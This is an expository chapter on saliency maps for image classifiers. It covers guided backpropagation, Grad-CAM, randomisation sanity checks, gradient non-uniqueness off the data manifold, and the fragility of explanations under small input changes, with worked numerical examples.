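The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation also produce clearer maps, by changing how derivatives pass back through a ReLU. The object is easy to recognise in these crisp maps, but much of the crispness comes from the photograph, and a network with random weights can produce a similar map.

### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular neuron. They set all other activations in its layer to zero and sent the remaining one back to the pixels through a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers in reverse. This works like backpropagation at max-pooling and convolutional layers, but at each ReLU the deconvolutional network removes negative values from the backward signal and ignores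 whether the ReLU was active in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined this rule with the ordinary one to make guided backpropagation. If $y$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the three rules pass on

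$$\underbrace{\mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R}_{\text{gradient}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R}_{\text{deconvolutional}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R}_{\text{guided}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For two neurons with forward inputs (2, −1) and backward signals (−3, 4), the gradient passes (−3, 0), the deconvolutional rule (0, 4) and guided backpropagation (0, 0).

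Only the gradient describes how the score responds to these neurons. A small increase in the first neuron's input lowers the score by three times that amount, and a small change to the second neuron's input has no effect because that neuron is inactive. The deconvolutional rule discards the first neuron's negative signal and passes a signal through the inactive neuron. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at the inactive neuron but still discards negative signals at every ReLU, so its map is not the derivative of the class score either.

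Deconvolutional maps have helped find faults in a network. In AlexNet's second layer, they showed regular artifacts that Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride of 4. Reducing the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 to 7 pixels removed the artifacts and improved classification. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of photographs with a grey square. A feature's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the region shown in its map, which suggests that the map was in the right place for that feature. But a map can be in the right place for a feature without explaining the class score. In one photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

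### Recovering the picture from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the maps' sharpness mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with every weight drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. They prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

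Suppose four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the image patch is (1, 0). The first two filters respond positively, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. For the patch (0, 1), the first and third filters respond positively, and their average is (0, 1). Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using positive weights from the layer above, so with many filters the sum points in the direction of the patch, and putting the patches back in their places reproduces the image.

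The plain gradient also uses only the active filters, but it multiplies them by both positive and negative signals, which cancel and leave noise. The deconvolutional rule keeps only positive signals but includes inactive filters, and random filters average to zero, so it gives noise too. With max-pooling, the backward signal goes to the position with the largest response, where the filter was probably active, so the deconvolutional rule also recovers the picture, though imperfectly.

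The number of filters needed grows with the number of inputs each filter covers. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours need at most around a thousand for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each neuron covers the whole picture, so recovery should be much harder. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons and a picture reduced to 64 × 64 pixels gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

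For trained networks, the argument is less rigorous. Trained first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues also compared histograms of the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms were very similar, so they inferred that maps traced back from any neuron in that layer would be nearly the same. This is weak evidence, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but on different inputs. The averaging argument may still apply, because guided backpropagation combines many positive signals whichever neuron it starts from.

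Direct tests of class sensitivity are more convincing. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the top class and randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient map changed greatly between classes, while the guided and deconvolutional maps hardly changed. Over 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient. But this was true even in an untrained VGG-16, whose class scores carry no learned meaning, so a large distance can be just noise. They also tested an adversarial change that made the trained network classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvolutional maps stayed almost the same.

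Nie and colleagues then loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the trained convolutional layers, the guided map showed less of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, the map barely changed when they also loaded the trained fully connected layers, which turn the features into class scores. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on some of what the network has learned, but very little on how it tells one class from another.

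### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM (2016) keeps the ordinary backward rule but stops at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each with a value for every position on a coarse grid. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

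$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

With two feature maps, (4, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 2, 0), and weights of 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is (2, −3, −1, 0). The ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 0, 0), so the map highlights only the first position. Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the map blurry. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

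### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the class scores down to the first layers. After each step they recomputed the maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

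One of their similarity measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They computed it with both signed and absolute values. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing their test. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network. In one example, a trained Inception v4 network and one with completely random weights produced virtually the same guided map of an X-ray from a challenge to estimate children's bone age.

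However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 scored high in similarity, close to those of the two methods that failed. "No change" also seems slightly too strong for guided backpropagation, since Nie and colleagues found that a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the picture, while the trained one filtered out part of it.

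In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a junco was still recognisable as a bird after several blocks of the network had become random. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which do not depend on the network's weights. With pixels (5, 1, 0, 0), the random gradients (1, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, 1, 2, −2) give products of (5, −2, 0, 0) and (−5, 1, 0, 0). The nonzero products have opposite signs, but their absolute values rank the pixels in the same order, and the zeros stay zero. On MNIST, where the background is black, such a map therefore shows the digit for almost any gradient.

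The second test randomised the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks on them until they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images. The networks could only reach this accuracy by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the true labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. The guided map also changed visibly, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients again kept the object's shape, while many signs changed.

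### A comparison with edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the guided maps. An edge detector would outline a bird whatever the label, so a viewer who sees that outline in a saliency map may mistake it for the reason the network chose "bird".

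To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network that applies one filter across the picture, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. For the row [1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5] and the filter (−2, 1), the filter's responses are −1, −1, 3, −5 and −5. Only the third is positive, so the gradient is [0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0], which marks the jump from 1 to 5. Within a uniform area, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there whatever the weights are.

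This analysis also covers the plain gradient, which passed the tests on Inception v3, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. An outline is also not wrong in itself, because networks do respond to edges. The comparison is mainly a reason not to judge maps by eye.

### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a correct map can also fail the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, may have the same problem.

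They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Each network was 99% accurate, and guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted whichever object the network had to name. In another task, they combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the picture from the first group of classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola) determined the label. After training, a ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate, and its maps marked the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network marked both pictures.

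These results, which rest mainly on example maps, show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. Nie and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, because trained convolutional layers can filter out patches. In the paired pictures the baboon is never relevant, so the network could learn to suppress baboon features for every label. Such suppression would not show that the method can separate evidence for an espresso from evidence for a banana.

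Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they object that this requirement may be too weak, since both methods meet it on their tasks. The original failure still matters on ordinary photographs. If trained and random networks give the same outline of a bird, the outline may be in the right place, but it doesn't show what the trained network has learned about birds.

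### Noise scores well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. In a deletion test that blurred the highest-ranked patches, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although all three do better on the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it according to each input's contribution, also outperformed the three gradient methods.

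The blur test may itself favour guided backpropagation. Blurring removes edges and texture, which guided maps mark, so an edge detector might also score well. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining benchmark, guided backpropagation had done no better than random pixels. Still, Binder and colleagues identify a real problem with the similarity scores. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

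where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, two maps with a covariance of 0.02 get a factor of about 0.51. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero and get 0.01. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that ignores the network and returns fresh noise each time gets nearly the best possible score. The plain gradient is noisy, so its good result may come partly from noise.

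Binder and colleagues also argue that top-down randomisation changes less than it appears to. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other, and its total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after the randomisation of one layer were clearly correlated, so the maps should be similar too.

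This explains why maps can stay similar while the lower layers are still trained, but not why guided maps stay recognisable when every layer is random. Skip connections can't explain the 2018 result either, because Inception v3 has none. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They want to keep the test as a yes-or-no check that randomisation has some effect, but stop using it to choose between methods that pass. They also note that the test replaces a realistic network with an implausible one, much as deletion tests replace realistic photographs with implausible ones.

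In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that the result of a sanity check can depend more on the network than on the method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, but that detector has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard, and its regularity raised SSIM even as the pattern moved across the picture. They scored how the maps changed by visually inspecting 15 detections.

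### The test in recent work

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but they do not agree on how much a map has to change. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases, provides unusually complete figures. *FedXCrop* (2026) gives the average rank correlation with the original map over 40 pictures of apple leaves, as more of the network becomes random from the top down:

| Part randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
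|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and advises caution about its otherwise better record of pointing at lesions. That seems a little harsh, because the high values occur while most of the feature layers are still trained, when Binder and colleagues expect similarity, and the gap between the methods is small once the whole network is random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats a correlation below 0.5 as a large change. Here, Grad-CAM falls below 0.5 at the first step and SmoothGrad at the third.

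Changing the similarity measure can reverse the conclusion about whether two maps are similar. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case in a small vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but its rank correlation was negative, and its top 10% of patches overlapped with the original's about as often as expected by chance.

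Some studies use the check loosely. *LAYER* (2025), on low back pain, randomised a network once, found that the average saliency of tissue layers dropped, and took this as confirmation that the maps rely on learned weights. But average saliency can fall while the pattern stays the same, for example if an edge map becomes fainter. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, recommends several random runs in case two maps are similar by chance.

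Hedström and colleagues' "efficient" version, described in *REPEAT* (2024), measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that maps are more scattered for a random network than for a trained one. If complexity rises from 8 to 10, the score is 0.25. This version also takes less computation, but noise still improves a method's score. Guided backpropagation might pass too, because it recovers more of the picture from a random network than from a trained one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines this version with a comparison of maps for different classes, which is closer to Nie and colleagues' test.

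*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and uses randomisation only as a complementary check. For one of its own methods, SplitLRP, the maps before and after randomising VGG16's last three fully connected layers have a rank correlation of about 1.00. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, some of that stability could be legitimate because the convolutional layers were still trained. *Playing the network backward* (2026) complicates this defence. It follows paths from the output back to the pixels, and these paths changed from the first randomised layer onward while some maps kept their structure. For individual images, the similarity of the maps barely predicted the similarity of the paths. A path can change without changing the network's sensitivity to a pixel, but a stable map is evidently weak evidence that the computation is stable.

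### Dependence on the weights is not faithfulness

Passing the randomisation tests does not establish that a method is faithful to the network, although *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes the tests as assessing faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights to generate random static would pass easily, since new weights would give new static, but its maps would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

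*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses Grad-CAM maps to check what its plant-disease classifier relies on, and concludes that it uses lesions and not the background. Even if Grad-CAM passed every randomisation test on that network, this would show only that the maps depend on the network's weights. Removing the lesions and the background separately would test more directly which of them the classifier uses.

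Planting a shortcut in the training data makes it possible to test whether a map highlights a feature the network is known to use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on pictures with a marker in one corner. The network's accuracy is 98% on marked pictures and 63% on clean ones, so it clearly uses the marker. On marked pictures, the brightest point falls in that corner 96% of the time for the gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM, but it rarely falls there for a network trained without the marker. On clean pictures, the figures for the network trained with the marker are 56% and 92%. The textbook takes Grad-CAM's higher figure as a sign that it detects the network's continued reliance on the corner. That interpretation may be right, since the marker's absence could also affect the score, but the higher figure could also be an artifact of Grad-CAM. Changing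 the empty corner and measuring the effect on the score would help determine which explanation is correct.

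## Networks that agree on every natural image but give different maps

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers changes how it classifies, so its saliency maps should change too. The reverse comparison uses two networks that behave identically on every natural image. Their maps for the same photograph can differ greatly, because behaviour on natural images does not determine the input gradient. A saliency map therefore does not describe that behaviour.

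### Two functions on one line

Suppose that pictures have two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and that $b$ is zero in every natural picture. Two classifiers compute a class score as

$$f = a, \qquad g = a + 10b$$

Both $f$ and $g$ give the picture (3, 0) a score of 3, and they agree on every other natural picture. But the gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and the gradient of $g$ is (1, 10). The saliency map of $g$ therefore gives $b$ ten times the value of $a$, although $b$ never affects the score of a natural picture.

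Training may not determine $w_2$ either. If gradient descent fits the score $w_1 a + w_2 b$ to natural pictures, each update to $w_2$ is proportional to $b$. Since $b$ is always zero, $w_2$ keeps its random starting value, which appears in the map. A penalty on large weights would shrink $w_2$ towards zero, but then the penalty, rather than the data, would determine this part of the map. Real networks are more constrained, because photographs do not lie exactly on a surface and a convolution uses the same weights at every position. The example shows that the effect is possible, but does not show how large it is in a trained network.

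Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, consider the best possible classifier, which computes each label's probability from the true distribution of images in each class. Even this classifier has no defined output off the image manifold, where those distributions are zero or undefined. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, point out that training determines a classifier's outputs only along the manifold, so someone could alter a network to change its maps while keeping its accuracy.

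Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives $(a, 0)$ for both $f$ and $g$, but only because the natural pictures lie along one of the axes. If $a = b$ in all natural pictures, then the functions $a$ and $a + 10(a - b)$ agree on them but have gradients (1, 0) and (11, −10). For the picture (1, 1), multiplying by the input changes neither gradient. Integrated gradients from a black reference gives the same two maps, even though every picture on its path is natural, because the derivatives at each point still depend on how the function changes off the line $a = b$.

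*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests the same construction on forecasting models. Each input has two readings, and the second is a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second reading, and another adds a term that is zero on all the data. For the model with the added term, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave the first reading an importance of 0.25, and integrated gradients gave it 0.20. The paper counts these values as errors because the first reading should have zero importance for both models.

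That verdict goes too far, because the models' behaviour on the data does not determine how to divide the credit between the two readings. A model that used only the first reading could make the same forecasts, so it is unclear why the second should get all the credit. Under one of the paper's own conditions, an input gets no credit if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. Here each reading determines the other, so neither would get any credit.

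### Adding the same function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a freedom that does not depend on which images are natural. Add any function $h(x)$ to every class score. The factor $e^{h(x)}$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + h}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + h}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}, \qquad \nabla(S_c + h) = \nabla S_c + \nabla h$$

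Adding the same function $h$ to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible image, including static, but adds the gradient of $h$ to every class's map. For example, if two classes have scores $a$ and $b$, the gradients with respect to $(a, b)$ are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding $h = 10b$ to both scores changes the gradients to (1, 10) and (0, 11), so both maps now emphasise $b$.

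Training places no direct constraint on $h$, because the training error depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class score and its gradient may carry no information about how the network tells classes apart. This affects the 2013 saliency map, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which all use class scores. The shift argument favours using probabilities instead, although scores are usually preferred because a class's probability can rise merely when other scores fall.

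Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the case for probabilities. The derivative of a class probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Adding $h$ to every score adds the derivative of $h$ to the first term in the brackets. It also adds the same amount to the sum, because the probabilities add up to one, so the two cancel. In the two-class example with $a = b$, the map for the first class is (0.25, −0.25) before and after the shift. Lerma and Lucas also point out that an input that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the classification but can look important in a map made from one score.

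These derivatives nearly vanish, however, when the network is confident. With two classes, the difference between the score gradients is multiplied by $P_1 P_2$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.001 at 99.9%. Rescaling the map restores its brightness, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can dominate gradients this small. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities for methods that average along a path, such as integrated gradients, and scores for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. Subtracting the average of all class scores before taking the gradient would also remove $h$, without the small factor.

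The choice also changes what the map shows. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map made from probabilities is a weighted sum of differences between the class's score map and those of the other classes, so anything that all the score maps share cancels out. If a network only distinguishes dog breeds, fur may raise every score equally and disappear from the map. The map can then help explain why the network chose one breed over another, but it doesn't show all the evidence for a dog.

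Using probabilities does not make the maps of $f$ and $g$ agree. If each function is the score of one class and a second class has a score of zero, the first class's probability $P$ is the same for both on every natural picture. Its gradients are $P(1-P)(1, 0)$ and $P(1-P)(1, 10)$, so the second entry for $g$ is still ten times the first. The function $h$ cancels because it never affects a probability, but the term $10b$ remains because it changes the probabilities for pictures that do not occur.

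Srinivas and Fleuret add in their appendix that two networks can have nearly the same training error on all inputs but very different gradients. A fast wave that barely changes the error can still dominate its derivative, as with the rippled sine wave in the account of SmoothGrad. How much this matters depends on whether trained networks contain such waves.

### Do class scores describe the images themselves?

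If gradients could be almost anything, it is surprising that the maps of ordinary networks often show the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores implicitly model how probable each image is. Reading $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant factor, as the joint probability density of image $x$ and class $c$ gives back the usual softmax probabilities. A class score then splits into two parts:

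$$S_c(x) = \log P_c(x) + \log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

The first part concerns the label. The second is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the image's density, whatever its class. Adding $h$ changes only this second part. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of $S_c$ points towards images that are more typical of class $c$ under the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that maps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the true distribution of images in the class.

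To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The first used score-matching, which fits the gradients of a model's log density to those of the true density without needing to know the true density. Their approximation of it penalises a network when noisy copies of a photograph have higher class scores than the original, and also penalises large gradients. The second used anti-score-matching, which instead rewards higher scores for noisy copies, up to a limit. The third had only the penalty on gradient size, and the fourth had ordinary training.

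They then generated images by gradient ascent on the class scores and checked how often a separately trained network recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The maps followed the same broad pattern, with score-matching and the gradient penalty giving clearer maps than ordinary training and anti-score-matching giving the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest with the picture's average value, then measured that network's accuracy. Accuracy held up best for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks. Those networks might simply tolerate altered pictures better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on a single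 ordinary network, using all four kinds of map to choose which pixels to replace. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks still did better than the ordinary network's own.

That result is awkward for the view that a saliency map explains one particular network, because another network's map was a better guide to which pixels this network did not need. The better maps may mainly show where the object is, which is useful to any competent classifier.

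The experiment shows that changing the implicit density changes the maps, but it does not establish that density is the cause. The gradient penalty produced more recognisable images than score-matching even though it does not explicitly fit a density, so smaller gradients may explain much of the improvement. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy pictures than to real ones, so its implicit model was wrong in at least some directions. Srinivas and Fleuret call density alignment a possible cause and do not settle why ordinary training would produce it. They advise against using score gradients for interpretation, except in networks trained with score-matching or a gradient penalty.

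### Shifting every pixel value

Some methods also depend on how a computer file records brightness. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, started with a network that classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate:

$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b$$

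Here $m$ is the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and accuracy (98.3%), and one network's output for each original digit matched the other's output for the shifted digit.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which passes back patterns learned from the data, gave identical maps for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps. If a stroke pixel has a value of 1 and a gradient of 2, and a background pixel has a value of 0 and a gradient of 3, the products are 2 and 0. After the shift, the pixel values are 0 and −1, so the products are 0 and −3, and the attribution has moved from the stroke to the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a reference of zero also gave different maps, as did SmoothGrad whenever the method it averaged did.

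Integrated gradients with a black reference was unaffected, because black shifted by the same amount as the picture. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every picture, this method also failed, and the pattern appeared in the map. Their black reference was a uniform picture filled with the darkest value, so it no longer matched a black picture with the pattern added.

These failures are easier to repair than the ones above. In the first experiment, zero represented black before the shift and white afterwards, so the two maps compared the digit with different reference pictures. A reference that shifts with the data would give the original map, even with the checkered pattern. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that zero is neutral, but weaker evidence about whether integrated gradients can work with a well-chosen reference. A method that passes this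 test may still be unreliable, since the plain gradient passes it and still differs between $f$ and $g$.

### Nearly identical pictures with different maps

A single network can also give very different maps for two pictures that look the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This was true for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which divides the score among the pixels by comparing activations with those for a reference input.

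Changes chosen to disrupt the maps altered them far more, while the labels stayed the same. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the map's emphasis moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

The overlap of nearly 30% under random noise is still far above chance, because the top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The bright areas may therefore stay in roughly the same place, but the exact ranking of pixels is not reliable. This matters in normal use, where camera noise and file compression also change pixel values slightly.

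Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that VGG-16 would produce the map of a different picture, such as the map of a cat for a photograph of a dog. They did this for six saliency methods, using 100 random ImageNet photographs for each. The alterations were hardly visible, every classification stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

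Guided backpropagation was one of the six methods. In the previous section, its map of a panda barely changed when an adversarial alteration changed the label. Evidently a map that barely changes under an alteration designed to change the label can still be vulnerable to one designed to change the map.

### Curvature and smoothing

For small changes $\delta$, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient as

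$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the direction that changed the map most was usually close to a right angle to the direction that changed the score most. A map can therefore change a great deal while the score stays nearly constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the images that give a class the same score form a surface in pixel space, like a contour line on a hill. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour line. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient changes direction where the surface bends.

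In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Consider the score

$$S = a + 2\max(0, b)$$

The pictures (1, −0.01) and (0.98, 0.01) both score 1. At the first, the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is (1, 0). At the second, it is active and the gradient is (1, 2). Changing each pixel by 0.02 takes $b$ from no influence to twice the influence of $a$.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map with a smoother function, the softplus, in place of each ReLU:

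$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

For a large $\beta$ this is almost a ReLU, and a smaller $\beta$ rounds off the corner. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients of the two pictures become approximately (1, 0.995) and (1, 1.005), so the maps are nearly identical. For softplus networks, under certain conditions, they prove the bound

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

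Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two images on the same surface, $d$ is the shortest distance between them along the surface, and $n$ is the gradient scaled to length one. The largest curvature is $\lambda_{\max}$, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Lowering $\beta$ reduces how much the gradient's direction can change. The bound also allows similar images to have very different gradient directions, because the shortest path along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between them.

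In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ to about 1 restored the original maps of manipulated photographs. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and for a network with a single ReLU, averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of noise is provably equivalent to using a softplus. Both kinds of smoothing also made new manipulations considerably harder, even when the search targeted the smoothed map. The softplus needs only one pass through the network.

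However, like SmoothGrad's average, the smoothed map describes a different function from the original network. In the example, the softplus version gives both pictures a score of about 2.38 instead of 1. It also gives $b$ almost the same influence as $a$, while the original network gives $b$ either no influence or twice as much as $a$.

### Whether such a map is false

The gradient (1, 10) is still correct, because raising $b$ by a small amount raises $g$ ten times as much as raising $a$ by the same amount. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The maps before and after a small alteration to a picture each correctly measure the network's sensitivity at that version of the picture, and they differ because the sensitivity changes so quickly.

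The map does not by itself show that $g$ relies on $b$ when it classifies natural pictures. Since $f$ classifies them the same way without using $b$, that conclusion needs further evidence that $b$ varies in practice. The shift by $h$ raises a similar problem. A score map correctly describes the score, but if the output of interest is a probability, part of the map may reflect something that never affects the probability.

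A network's behaviour on natural images determines the part of its gradient that lies along the image manifold. Projecting (1, 10) onto the line $b = 0$ gives (1, 0), which is also the projected gradient of $f$. On the line $a = b$, the gradients (1, 0) and (11, −10) both project to (0.5, 0.5). Anders and colleagues propose this projection as a remedy. For photographs, the manifold must be estimated, and an error in that estimate would cause an error in the map.

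*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* estimated manifolds with variational autoencoders, networks that compress pictures to a few numbers and reconstruct the pictures from those numbers. On five datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, a map looked more structured and explanatory when a larger share of it lay along the estimated manifold. This share was generally larger for integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input than for the plain gradient. The paper treats alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful map.

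### Stability across training runs and methods

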